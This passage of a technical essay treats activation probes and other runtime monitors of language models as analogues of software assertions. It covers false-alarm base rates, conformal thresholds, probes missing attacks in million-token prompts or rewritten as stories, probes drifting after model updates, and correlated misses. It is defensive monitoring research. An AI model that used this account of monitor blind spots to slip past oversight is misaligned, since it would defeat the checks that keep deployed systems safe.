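The main contribution of Nazeri and colleagues is a lower bound, free of sampling error, on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer. Multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If one harmful answer has probability 0.00002, the total probability of harm is at least 0.00002. To find such answers, they compute the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless responses, and use it as a direction to steer the model toward harm. A poorly chosen direction finds fewer harmful answers, but the bound remains valid because it uses the unmodified model's probabilities. It still relies on a classifier or a person to judge which answers are harmful.

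A probe is small enough to verify even when the model it monitors is too large. The example in the previous section had weights of 1.2, 0.4 and −2 and a total of 0.5 before conversion to a probability. If each of the three activations can vary by up to 0.1, the total can change by at most 0.1 × (1.2 + 0.4 + 2) = 0.36. The total therefore stays between 0.14 and 0.86, and the probe's score stays between 0.53 and 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe raises an alarm for all activations within that range of variation.

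In a similar task from the competition, small networks classify sentences that a language model has converted into lists of numbers. The verifier has to prove that a network gives the same class to every point in a box around several rewordings of a sentence. Another rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

### When an alarm involves no fault

In ordinary software, a failed assertion means something is wrong with the code, its inputs, the assertion or, rarely, the hardware. A failed precondition usually points to the code that called a function, and a failed postcondition to the function itself. Once a programmer fixes the fault, the assertion should stop failing.

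A probe can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong with the network, the inputs or the probe. The scores of harmful and harmless exchanges usually overlap, so a threshold low enough to catch most of the harmful ones will also flag some harmless ones. Whoever chose the threshold accepted these errors in advance. Checksums in floating-point arithmetic also raise false alarms, though to a lesser degree, which is why Khosla aimed for one per million multiplications rather than none.

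The value of an alarm therefore depends on how common the condition is. Suppose 1 exchange in 10,000 is bad, and a probe catches 90% of the bad exchanges and raises false alarms on 0.1% of the good ones. In a million exchanges, 100 are bad and the probe catches 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 good ones. Only 90 of about 1,090 alarms, or 8%, are real. In general, if b is the share of exchanges that are bad (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

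share of alarms that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

With a detection rate of 90%, the formula gives these results:

| False-alarm rate | 1 in 100 is bad | 1 in 1,000 is bad | 1 in 10,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 47% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 47% |

When bad exchanges are rare, a lower false-alarm rate helps far more than better detection. In the original example, raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% would increase the share of alarms that are real only from 8.3% to 9.0%. Reducing the false-alarm rate by a factor of ten would increase it to 47%.

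Although only 8% of the exchanges it flags are bad, the probe is still useful because it reduces a million exchanges to about 1,090 that deserve a second look. A pass also lowers the chance that an exchange is bad from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100,000, since the probe lets through 10 bad exchanges and nearly 999,000 good ones.

Test sets can make alarms look much more reliable than they would be in deployment, because they usually contain a large share of bad examples. GAVEL's test for online-shopping scams used 100 scams and 500 harmless conversations. A 90% detection rate and a 4% false-alarm rate give 90 real alarms and 20 false ones, so 82% of the alarms are real. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were a scam, only 0.2% of the alarms would be real at the same rates.

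A check can raise no false alarms on a small test set and still raise mostly false alarms in deployment. GAVEL raised none on the 500 harmless conversations in its phishing test. By the same kind of calculation that Nazeri and colleagues use, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.74%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if 1 conversation in 10,000 were phishing, about 99% of the alarms would be false. The 0.74% bound also assumes that the test conversations resemble live traffic.

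### A chance of error at every token

Many probes compute a score for every token, which gives them many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a probe does so on 1 token in 100,000, and that its errors on different tokens are independent. The chance that it raises at least one false alarm in a response of n tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.

If a probe has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm on each token, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 2% of 2,000-token responses and 63% of 100,000-token agent runs. If 1 response in 10,000 is bad and the probe catches 90% of those, a 2% false-alarm rate means that fewer than 1 alarm in 200 is real. To lower the rate for a 2,000-token response to 0.1%, the probe could raise only about one false alarm per two million tokens.

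The errors are unlikely to be independent, because neighboring tokens share most of their context. A harmless passage that looks suspicious may set off the alarm on several tokens in a row. If false alarms always came in runs of ten, the 2% would fall to about 0.2%. However the errors are related, the chance can't exceed 2,000 × 0.00001 = 2%, by the union bound, so the figure for independent errors is close to the worst case. Developers can avoid estimating how the errors are related by measuring the false-alarm rate on whole responses, using the highest score in each.

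### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration is a way of choosing a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below a set limit. The developer collects n harmless responses that were not used to train the probe and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. If the limit is α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 999 responses and a limit of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score, counting from the lowest. A new harmless response sets off an alarm only if its score is higher, which puts it among the ten highest of the 1,000 scores. If all 1,000 responses are exchangeable (equally likely to have arrived in any order), the new one is no more likely than any other to be in the top ten, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. The check on a single neuron's range relied on the same argument, with the most extreme recorded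 values as the thresholds.

This method is attractive because it assumes nothing about the distribution of the scores or the quality of the probe. According to Kaulen and colleagues, one of the competition's verifiers also uses conformal prediction for networks too large for its other methods, and gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof. Strict limits require a lot of data. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, the developer needs at least 99,999 harmless responses. With fewer, the position given by the formula is past the end of the list, and the only threshold that meets the guarantee is one that never raises an alarm.

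The 1% is an average over all the sets of calibration responses that the developer might have collected. Any particular set gives a threshold that is somewhat too high or too low, and the developer uses that threshold for every later response. If the responses are independent and no two scores are equal, about nine in ten sets of 999 responses will give an actual false-alarm rate between 0.5% and 1.6%. The guarantee fails if later traffic differs from the calibration responses, as it often does.

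The 1% is also an average over harmless responses, so it isn't guaranteed for any particular kind of response. Suppose 90% of harmless responses are in English, and the probe flags 0.1% of these but 9.1% of those in other languages. The overall rate is 1%, but a harmless response in another language is 91 times as likely to be flagged as one in English. A developer can calibrate a separate threshold for each language, but this requires enough harmless responses in each, and the result is still an average within each language. The guarantee also doesn't mean that a flagged response has a 99% chance of being harmful. That chance also depends on the base rate of harmful responses and the probe's detection rate, and conformal calibration on harmless responses uses neither.

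For the same reason, it guarantees nothing about misses. A probe that ignored the network and scored responses at random would also meet the 1% limit, but it would catch only about 1% of the harmful responses, so its alarms would carry no information. A developer could calibrate on harmful examples to limit the miss rate, but that limit would hold only if future harmful responses were exchangeable with those examples, and people who want to evade the check will try to make theirs different.

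## What happens to a check when the inputs or the model change?

A threshold's guarantee holds only for inputs like the calibration examples, and only on the network that produced their activations. The inputs and the network can both change after deployment. Engineers who reuse ordinary software face the same problem. A famous example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight in June 1996.

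### The limit that Ariane 5 inherited

Ariane 5 reused Ariane 4's navigation software almost unchanged. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the rocket's loss to a routine that converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit and the conversion raised an exception (an error signal that interrupts the program). The navigation computer then shut down, as its specification required after any exception. Its backup ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

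The engineers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected to limit the computer's workload. They believed these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had tested this belief against Ariane 5's trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the navigation system's specification.

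Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argued that the code itself should have stated the limit as a precondition:

horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias

Jézéquel and Meyer gave three reasons why stating the precondition would probably have prevented the crash. The team could have switched assertions on during testing. It could also have left them on in flight, though they doubted the workload would have allowed it. Most importantly, reviewers would have compared every call with its precondition and noticed that Ariane 5 didn't meet this one.

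Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, found none of this convincing. A programmer would have had to write a correct assertion for a condition that the team thought could hardly fail. Reviewers would then have needed the trajectory to check it, but the specification left the trajectory out. An assertion would not have helped in testing either, because nobody ran the real navigation units through an Ariane 5 flight profile. Such a test would have exposed the fault without an assertion, because the conversion itself raised an exception. In flight, a failed assertion would also have raised an exception, and the computer would still have shut down.

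Garlington also found mistakes in the proposed precondition. It sets no lower limit, and it applies to an integer, although the failure occurred while the software was still converting a floating-point number. Jézéquel later replied that the article had been much less ambitious than Garlington assumed.

Garlington's account of what would have happened in 1996 is more convincing. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld (1998) broadly agreed with it and classified the failure as a requirements error, but he still thought that programmers should document the ranges their code assumes. Writing down a limit helps only if someone later compares it with the new conditions, but nobody can make that comparison if the limit was never written down. The Board similarly recommended a mandatory "declaration of limitation" for every mission-critical device.

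### Short training prompts and million-token inputs

A probe also has limits, which come from its training examples without anyone choosing them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one that researchers at Google DeepMind found while training probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training prompts were short, but Gemini accepts about a million tokens. To test the probes on long inputs, the researchers inserted short requests into code from public repositories. The harmless prompts in this test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

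The trouble came from how the probes combined information from different tokens. The simplest probe gives each token a linear score and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 4 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 1.5, but in a prompt of a million tokens it is almost exactly −1, because the request is too small a share of the prompt to affect the average much.

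An attention probe runs each token's activations through a small neural network, then averages the results using learned weights that favor the relevant tokens. This helps, but a long enough prompt still dilutes the harmful tokens. If each harmful token counts 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the 50 harmful tokens carry 83% of the weight in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, and the score is about 3.2. In a prompt of a million tokens, they carry only 5%, and the score falls to −0.75.

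Kramár and colleagues tried three main repairs, all trained on short prompts only:

- MultiMax replaces the average with the highest score of any single token. It does this separately for several sets of learned weights, called heads, and adds up the results.
- The rolling-means probe takes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. In the example above, a window inside the harmful request scores 4 however long the prompt is.
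- AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, searched about 2,500 designs. It arrived at variants of MultiMax on its own.

For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data, which contained no long prompts. They also trained one attention probe on long prompts for comparison and had Gemini 2.5 Flash itself judge the prompts.

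| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 29.3% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 30.5% |
| Rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 26.3% |
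| AlphaEvolve's final design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 13.5% |

The ordinary attention probe looked fine on short prompts but missed nearly nine in ten attacks in long ones. (The paper's text says the probe raises too many alarms on long prompts, but the results show the opposite.) Training on long prompts solved the problem but raised the training cost 22-fold, because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. The rolling-means probe did nearly as well without that expense.

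Taking a maximum, like any per-token alarm, makes false alarms more likely in longer prompts. One version of MultiMax with 20 heads missed no long attacks but raised false alarms on 82% of the long harmless prompts. A ten-token window is a compromise, since a single odd token affects it less.

To rank the classifiers, Kramár and colleagues combined all the error rates into one weighted score. They report weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions, but their published scores fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks. The published error is 2.6% for the rolling-means probe and 2.0% for Flash. With the stated weight, the errors would be about 4.2% and 3.1%. Either way, the probe is somewhat worse than Flash but costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

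In further experiments, the rolling-means probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the error bars were wide. But the repair was specific to length, and the probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

Google has since deployed probes in Gemini products to detect misuse for cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed this deployment, but the main text of their paper does not include the architecture Google uses.

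### Checking whether the inputs have changed

An operator can also monitor the inputs directly. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues (2025) treat detecting distribution shift (a difference between the inputs a network was built on and those it receives in use) as a form of runtime verification. The condition to verify is then that the inputs still resemble those used to measure the network's performance.

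This can tell an operator how much to trust the network overall, even without labels for the live traffic. Suppose a network is right on 95% of familiar inputs and 70% of shifted ones, and a shift detector flags 90% of shifted inputs and 5% of familiar ones. If the detector flags 22% of today's traffic, the shifted share s satisfies

0.9s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.22,

so s is 20%. The network's expected accuracy today is therefore 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. The estimate is only as good as the figure of 70%, which somebody must have measured on a similar shift. A new kind of shift may do more damage or escape the detector.

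A program can detect some shifts without a learned detector. For example, the Gemini probes failed on long prompts, and a program can count tokens exactly. An operator who had tested a probe only up to 10,000 tokens could assert that prompts stay within that limit and send longer ones to another classifier. Other shifts, such as a new way of disguising an attack, are much harder to describe in advance.

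### Fine-tuning and quantization

Ariane 5 ran the same code under different conditions. Language model developers often change the network as well, but keep the same probe. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes for four properties on two small models, then updated the models and ran the original probes on the new activations.

Duan measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Some updates quantized the model, storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with little compute by training small matrices and adding them to the existing weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

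| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on method | 1.9% of cases | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.04 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.06 | 54% | 14% |

Quantization is meant to preserve the network's behavior, so it changes the activations little. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) found that it changed the separation of monitored concepts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by at most 4.4%. Checksums on matrix multiplication, by contrast, are more sensitive to quantization than to fine-tuning, because they hold for any weights but need a new tolerance when a new number format changes the rounding.

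Across all updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the networks had usually kept the information.

Duan could often fix the old probe without labels by running the same texts through both versions of the model and fitting a matrix that converts new activations into old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed repair, but Duan used a lenient standard, counting a case as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUC or rose above 0.70.

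### The same ranking, a different alarm rate

AUC can also stay the same while a check stops working, because it depends only on the order of the scores and ignores the threshold. Suppose harmless prompts have scores with a mean of 0 and harmful ones a mean of 2, both following bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms. Now let an update add or subtract the same amount from every score:

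| Change to every score | AUC | False alarms | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 1% | 37% |
| +1 | 0.92 | 9% | 75% |
| −1 | 0.92 | 0.04% | 9% |

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found much the same in real models. They set thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate, then applied the unchanged probes and thresholds after 16 public model updates, testing two of the updates on two datasets, for 18 tests in all. After the update from Mistral-7B's base model to a chat model, the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 15%, while AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. After the update from Mistral's first chat model to its second, the probe's detection rate fell from 74% to 37%, while AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. None of the 18 tests would have counted as a failure by Duan's criteria.

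The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. Many of these updates turned a base model into a chat model, which few operators would do while a probe was in use. Four were more realistic upgrades from one released chat model to the next. One more than doubled the false-alarm rate, one cut it by about 95%, and two hardly changed it. The upgrade that raised the rate also changed the standard text around each prompt, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

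Updates intended to make a model safer can be especially disruptive, even though an operator might assume they need less checking than others. After 25 steps of fine-tuning, the false-alarm rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with a general instruction dataset and 21 times its target with a safety dataset.

The simple repair is to reset the threshold. Shire and Kim did this by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model, which brought the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target in all nine tests where they report it. Resetting the threshold cannot restore lost detection, though. After Mistral-7B changed from the base to the chat model, the probe with its new threshold caught 35% of the harmful prompts in one dataset, down from 40%, and 63% in the other, down from 71%. Duan instead converted new activations into old ones, which preserved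 AUC but often left the false-alarm rate well off target, so an operator who uses this repair should also reset the threshold.

These experiments tested probes, but the same kind of shift can affect the recorded activation ranges described earlier. In the example with 512 neurons and limits of ±3.72 standard deviations, at most 10% of ordinary inputs fell outside the box. If an update moved every neuron's average by half a standard deviation, that maximum would rise to 33%.

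### Moving a probe to a different model

If the new model has a different number of activations per layer, the old probe can't run at all. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get around this by describing each input through its similarity to a fixed list of 300 or 600 example texts, called anchors. For an input with activations u and an anchor with activations v, the similarity is the angle

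arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)).

Researchers can compute these angles for any model, however many activations it has, and the probe uses the angles instead of the activations. On average, probes moved to another model kept at least 85% of their AUC above chance, but the result depended heavily on the task. AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.73 for predicting the correct answer to two-choice TruthfulQA questions and hardly changed on a similar MMLU test. The anchored probes also lost less AUC than standard ones when the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model, which lowered the standard probes' AUC by 0.08 to 0.10.

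Other studies agree that probes keep much of their performance when the new model is derived from the old one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests still work on reasoning models made from the base model. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes moved between base and final models with little loss when they read activations at the text itself, but only partly worked when they read at the position where the model forms its answer.

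A probe moved from one model to another still needs testing, even when the two models' activations match closely. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), flexible conversions fitted the anchor texts better than simple rotations did, but left probes working less well. Shire and Kim compared the base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The two models' activations scored at least 0.99 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity, but the false-alarm rate still more than tripled.

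### What has to travel with the check

Assertions have an advantage over probes when the program changes, because they sit in the source code. A programmer who edits a function sees its assertions, and the tests run them again after each change. If someone removes a variable that an assertion mentions, most compilers will report an error. A probe gives no such warning when the model changes. If the new model has the same number of activations, the probe still produces a score, but the score may mean something different from before.

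The operator therefore has to supply the connection that source code provides. The simplest part is to tie each check to a model version, using a hash of the weights, and block the check from running on any other version until someone has tested it there. The operator should also record the number format and the standard text around each prompt, since changing either can change the activations.

The check also needs a **stated input range**, such as the prompt lengths, languages and kinds of conversation on which someone has measured its error rates. The program can enforce some of these limits. Others will only be notes for people who reuse the check, but Ariane's engineers did not have even notes of this kind.

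A **retained test set** needs harmless examples to set the threshold and harmful ones to measure detection. If the target false-alarm rate is low, the set needs many harmless examples. At a rate of 1%, 1,000 harmless prompts should produce about 10 alarms, and 15 could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 prompts, the expected number is about 50, and 75 would be a clear sign that the rate had risen. The examples also need to be updated as the traffic changes. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which a new threshold restored the false-alarm rate only when the harmless examples came from the same population as the original ones.

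Finally, the team running the check should write a **rule for retiring it** before the results come in. Otherwise it would be tempting to keep whatever is already running. In the Mistral example, the probe with its new threshold caught about 88% as many harmful prompts as before on both datasets. That would be enough to keep the probe if the rule set the minimum at 80%, but not if it set the minimum at 90%.

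Developers should also remove a check when the reason for it no longer applies. The routine that brought down Ariane 5 did nothing useful after lift-off. It kept running into the flight because, on Ariane 4, this let crews restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this feature.

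## Does a check fail on the same inputs as the network it checks?

Ariane 5's backup navigation computer was no help because it ran the same software as the main one. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when two supposedly separate components fail on the same input. A second copy protects against a broken chip but not against a mistake in the program. N-version programming is meant to protect against such mistakes. Several people write the same program separately, and the versions vote on each answer. If the programmers' mistakes are unrelated, two versions should rarely fail together.

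### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from one specification. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. They all used the same function for comparing numbers, so that rounding differences would not count as failures. Each version then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from every version.

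Knight and Leveson ran the 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a well-tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But 1,255 inputs made at least two versions fail, and two of those inputs made eight fail.

Some coincidences would happen anyway. If version i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

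P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

If failures were independent, the probability of two or more on the same input would be 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability of no failures and P₁ the probability of exactly one. With the measured failure rates, this comes to about 127 inputs in a million, a tenth of the number observed. The standard deviation is about 11, so the observed number is roughly 100 standard deviations above the expected one. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

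In some pairs of versions, one version failed on every input where the other failed. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times, including on all 323 inputs where version 8 failed. If their failures had been independent, they would have coincided less than once on average. Many other pairs never failed together.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another version fail 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

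### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who advocated N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment had measured the quality of a class project. They said that the programs were small, that the students who wrote them had followed no prescribed method, and that 200 tests were too few for critical software. They also argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if several versions make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson had counted every case in which a majority of versions failed, whether or not their errors were similar. UCLA's own experiment, which used a stricter process, had found few identical faults.

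Knight and Leveson answered these points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results. The students had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and the average failure rate of 0.07% was lower than any UCLA had published. If most versions fail, the system can't do its job, whether or not their wrong answers match. UCLA's programs were small too, and its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which left less room for the versions to differ. UCLA had also counted identical faults without testing whether the versions failed on the same inputs. That count could miss shared failures, because Knight and Leveson had found seemingly unrelated faults, in different parts of different programs, that caused failures on the same inputs.

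The objection to using students is harder to answer, though it applied to the critics' experiments as well. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that caused failures on some of the same inputs as the faults of a student with no professional experience. The best reply is *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which describes a NASA project that also found that failures were not independent. The project used 20 programs, 921,000 inputs and a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics was on the team.

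Voting helped a good deal in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but less than independence would have predicted. A single version failed on average on 7 inputs in 10,000, and a system of three versions on 4 in 100,000. Independence would have predicted about 1 in a million, so an engineer who relied on it would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with many versions because language models make them cheap.

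### When the probe and the network miss the same input

A probe is less independent of its network than any of these programs were of each other. Even the second program that a student wrote in 1990 to check the first did its own calculation from the input, whereas a probe starts from activations the network has already computed. If the network mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, its activations may represent the request as harmless, and then the network answers and the probe raises no alarm.

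Let A be the event that a model fails to refuse a harmful request, and B the event that the probe fails to flag it. Then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability that the probe misses a request that the model has also missed. If the two are independent, P(B | A) is just the probe's ordinary miss rate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the same dependence through the correlation ρ between two detectors' misses. If their miss rates are p₁ and p₂,

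P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose the model refuses 90% of harmful requests and the probe flags 90% of them. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the model fails to refuse 100.

| Share of those 100 that the probe also misses | Correlation | Requests that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10 |
| 35% | 0.28 | 35 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 90 |

In the last row, two 90% detectors together miss 9% of harmful requests, barely less than the 10% that one misses alone. The probe still flags 900 harmful requests, but the model would have refused 890 of them without it. The probe's detection rate on all harmful requests is the same in all three cases, so the developer has to measure it on the harmful requests that the model answers.

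### How much the errors overlap in practice

Whether a check fails on the same inputs as the network seems to depend on the kind of mistake. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, gave two small language models 12,293 factual prompts to complete. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the output changed. When a model wrongly gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, it relies on a real association between the two, so blocking the name changes the output a lot. The change is smaller when the model has no information about the person and the birthplace is a guess.

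Probes on the Llama model separated correct answers from guesses with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93, but they separated correct answers from errors of association with an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.69. The model apparently recalls a wrong association in much the same way as a right one. Some of this resemblance comes from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors, since they counted an error as one of association only if it relied on the subject at least as much as the average correct answer did. Errors of association made up 16% of Llama's errors and were most common for well-known subjects.

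*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines errors that a model repeats every time it answers a question. On science questions, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.79 for these errors and 0.92 for errors that varied between attempts. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the repeated ones, so as models improve, a larger share of their errors may be hard for probes to detect.

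Tan and colleagues then gave the answers to a second model and combined a probe on its activations with the original probe. This raised the AUC for repeated errors from 0.79 to 0.87. The second model helps because it often doesn't share the mistake. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. A larger second model also helped more. In another test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised the AUC from 0.825 to 0.845, and the 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879.

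There is also good evidence that when a model gives a wrong answer, its activations can reveal the error even if its output does not. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examined cases where models gave the same answer to a financial question eight times in a row. Probes detected errors among these answers with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best signal from the output. But the probe's AUC fell by 0.07 to 0.16 on a different set of financial questions. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.953 for a probe on a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.823 for comparing five attempts at the same problem. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe method reached only 0.669.

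Probes also combine well with monitors that read the text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found that adding a language-model monitor to a probe improved results even when the monitor was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two external classifiers, which are separate language models trained to read the conversation. The comparison used about 7,000 exchanges from people who were trying to get past Anthropic's safeguards. Averaging the probe's score with that of the better external classifier let fewer harmful answers through than combining the two external classifiers.

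The probe's scores were also less correlated with that classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. This correlation covers all the scores, so it is only indirect evidence about shared misses. A more direct measure is the number of times the model gave a harmful answer and the check failed to flag it. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the test set, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

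Checks that read activations can still make correlated errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on claims whose truth was known. When two different models were paired, 9.1% of the false claims were accepted by both models' probes, and 13.3% by both models' own yes-or-no answers. The probes did better because each was more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors (0.28 against 0.25). Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation but hardly changed the share of false claims that both probes accepted. Every pair combined two checks of the same kind, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's, and mixing kinds of check may well help more than mixing models.

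How to combine two checks depends on which errors they share. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out that raising an alarm when either check is triggered helps if the checks miss different problems, and requiring both to be triggered helps if their false alarms occur on different inputs. With the first option, the combined false-alarm rate can be as high as the sum of the two checks' rates.

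### Cars that flicker

A check is less likely to repeat a network's mistake if it uses information the network never had. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes checks of this kind, named after program assertions. A model assertion is a function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious an apparent error is, with zero meaning no alarm. For example, a short program can compare video frames and flag a car that is detected in one frame, missed in the next and detected again in the one after. The network can't notice this because it processes each image separately. Another program checks that each vehicle found by LIDAR, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, overlaps a vehicle found by the camera.

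Kang and colleagues wrote six assertions, each in at most 60 lines of code, and examined 50 random alarms from each.

| Application | What the assertion expects | Alarms with a real error in the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Television news | A face keeps the same identity, gender and hair color within a scene | 100% |
| Street video | A vehicle doesn't vanish and quickly return | 96% |
| Street video | A vehicle doesn't appear for only a moment | 88% |
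| Street video | Three vehicles don't overlap heavily | 100% |
| Self-driving cars | LIDAR and camera agree | 98% |
| Heart recordings | The diagnosis doesn't change and change back within 30 seconds | 100% |

With 50 alarms, a result of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 94%. These figures are still excellent compared with those of most activation monitors. Some of the errors in the street video were among the network's most confident detections, so a check based on its confidence would have passed them. Kang and colleagues did not report how many errors the assertions missed. An assertion that looks for flickering will miss a car that the network overlooks in every frame, and one that compares two sensors will miss a pedestrian that neither sensor detects.

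The networks in these experiments are now old, but the idea spread. Kang and colleagues list the activation boxes of Henzinger and colleagues as an extension of an early version of their work. The boxes apply the idea inside the network but without outside knowledge, because their limits come only from the network's own activations.

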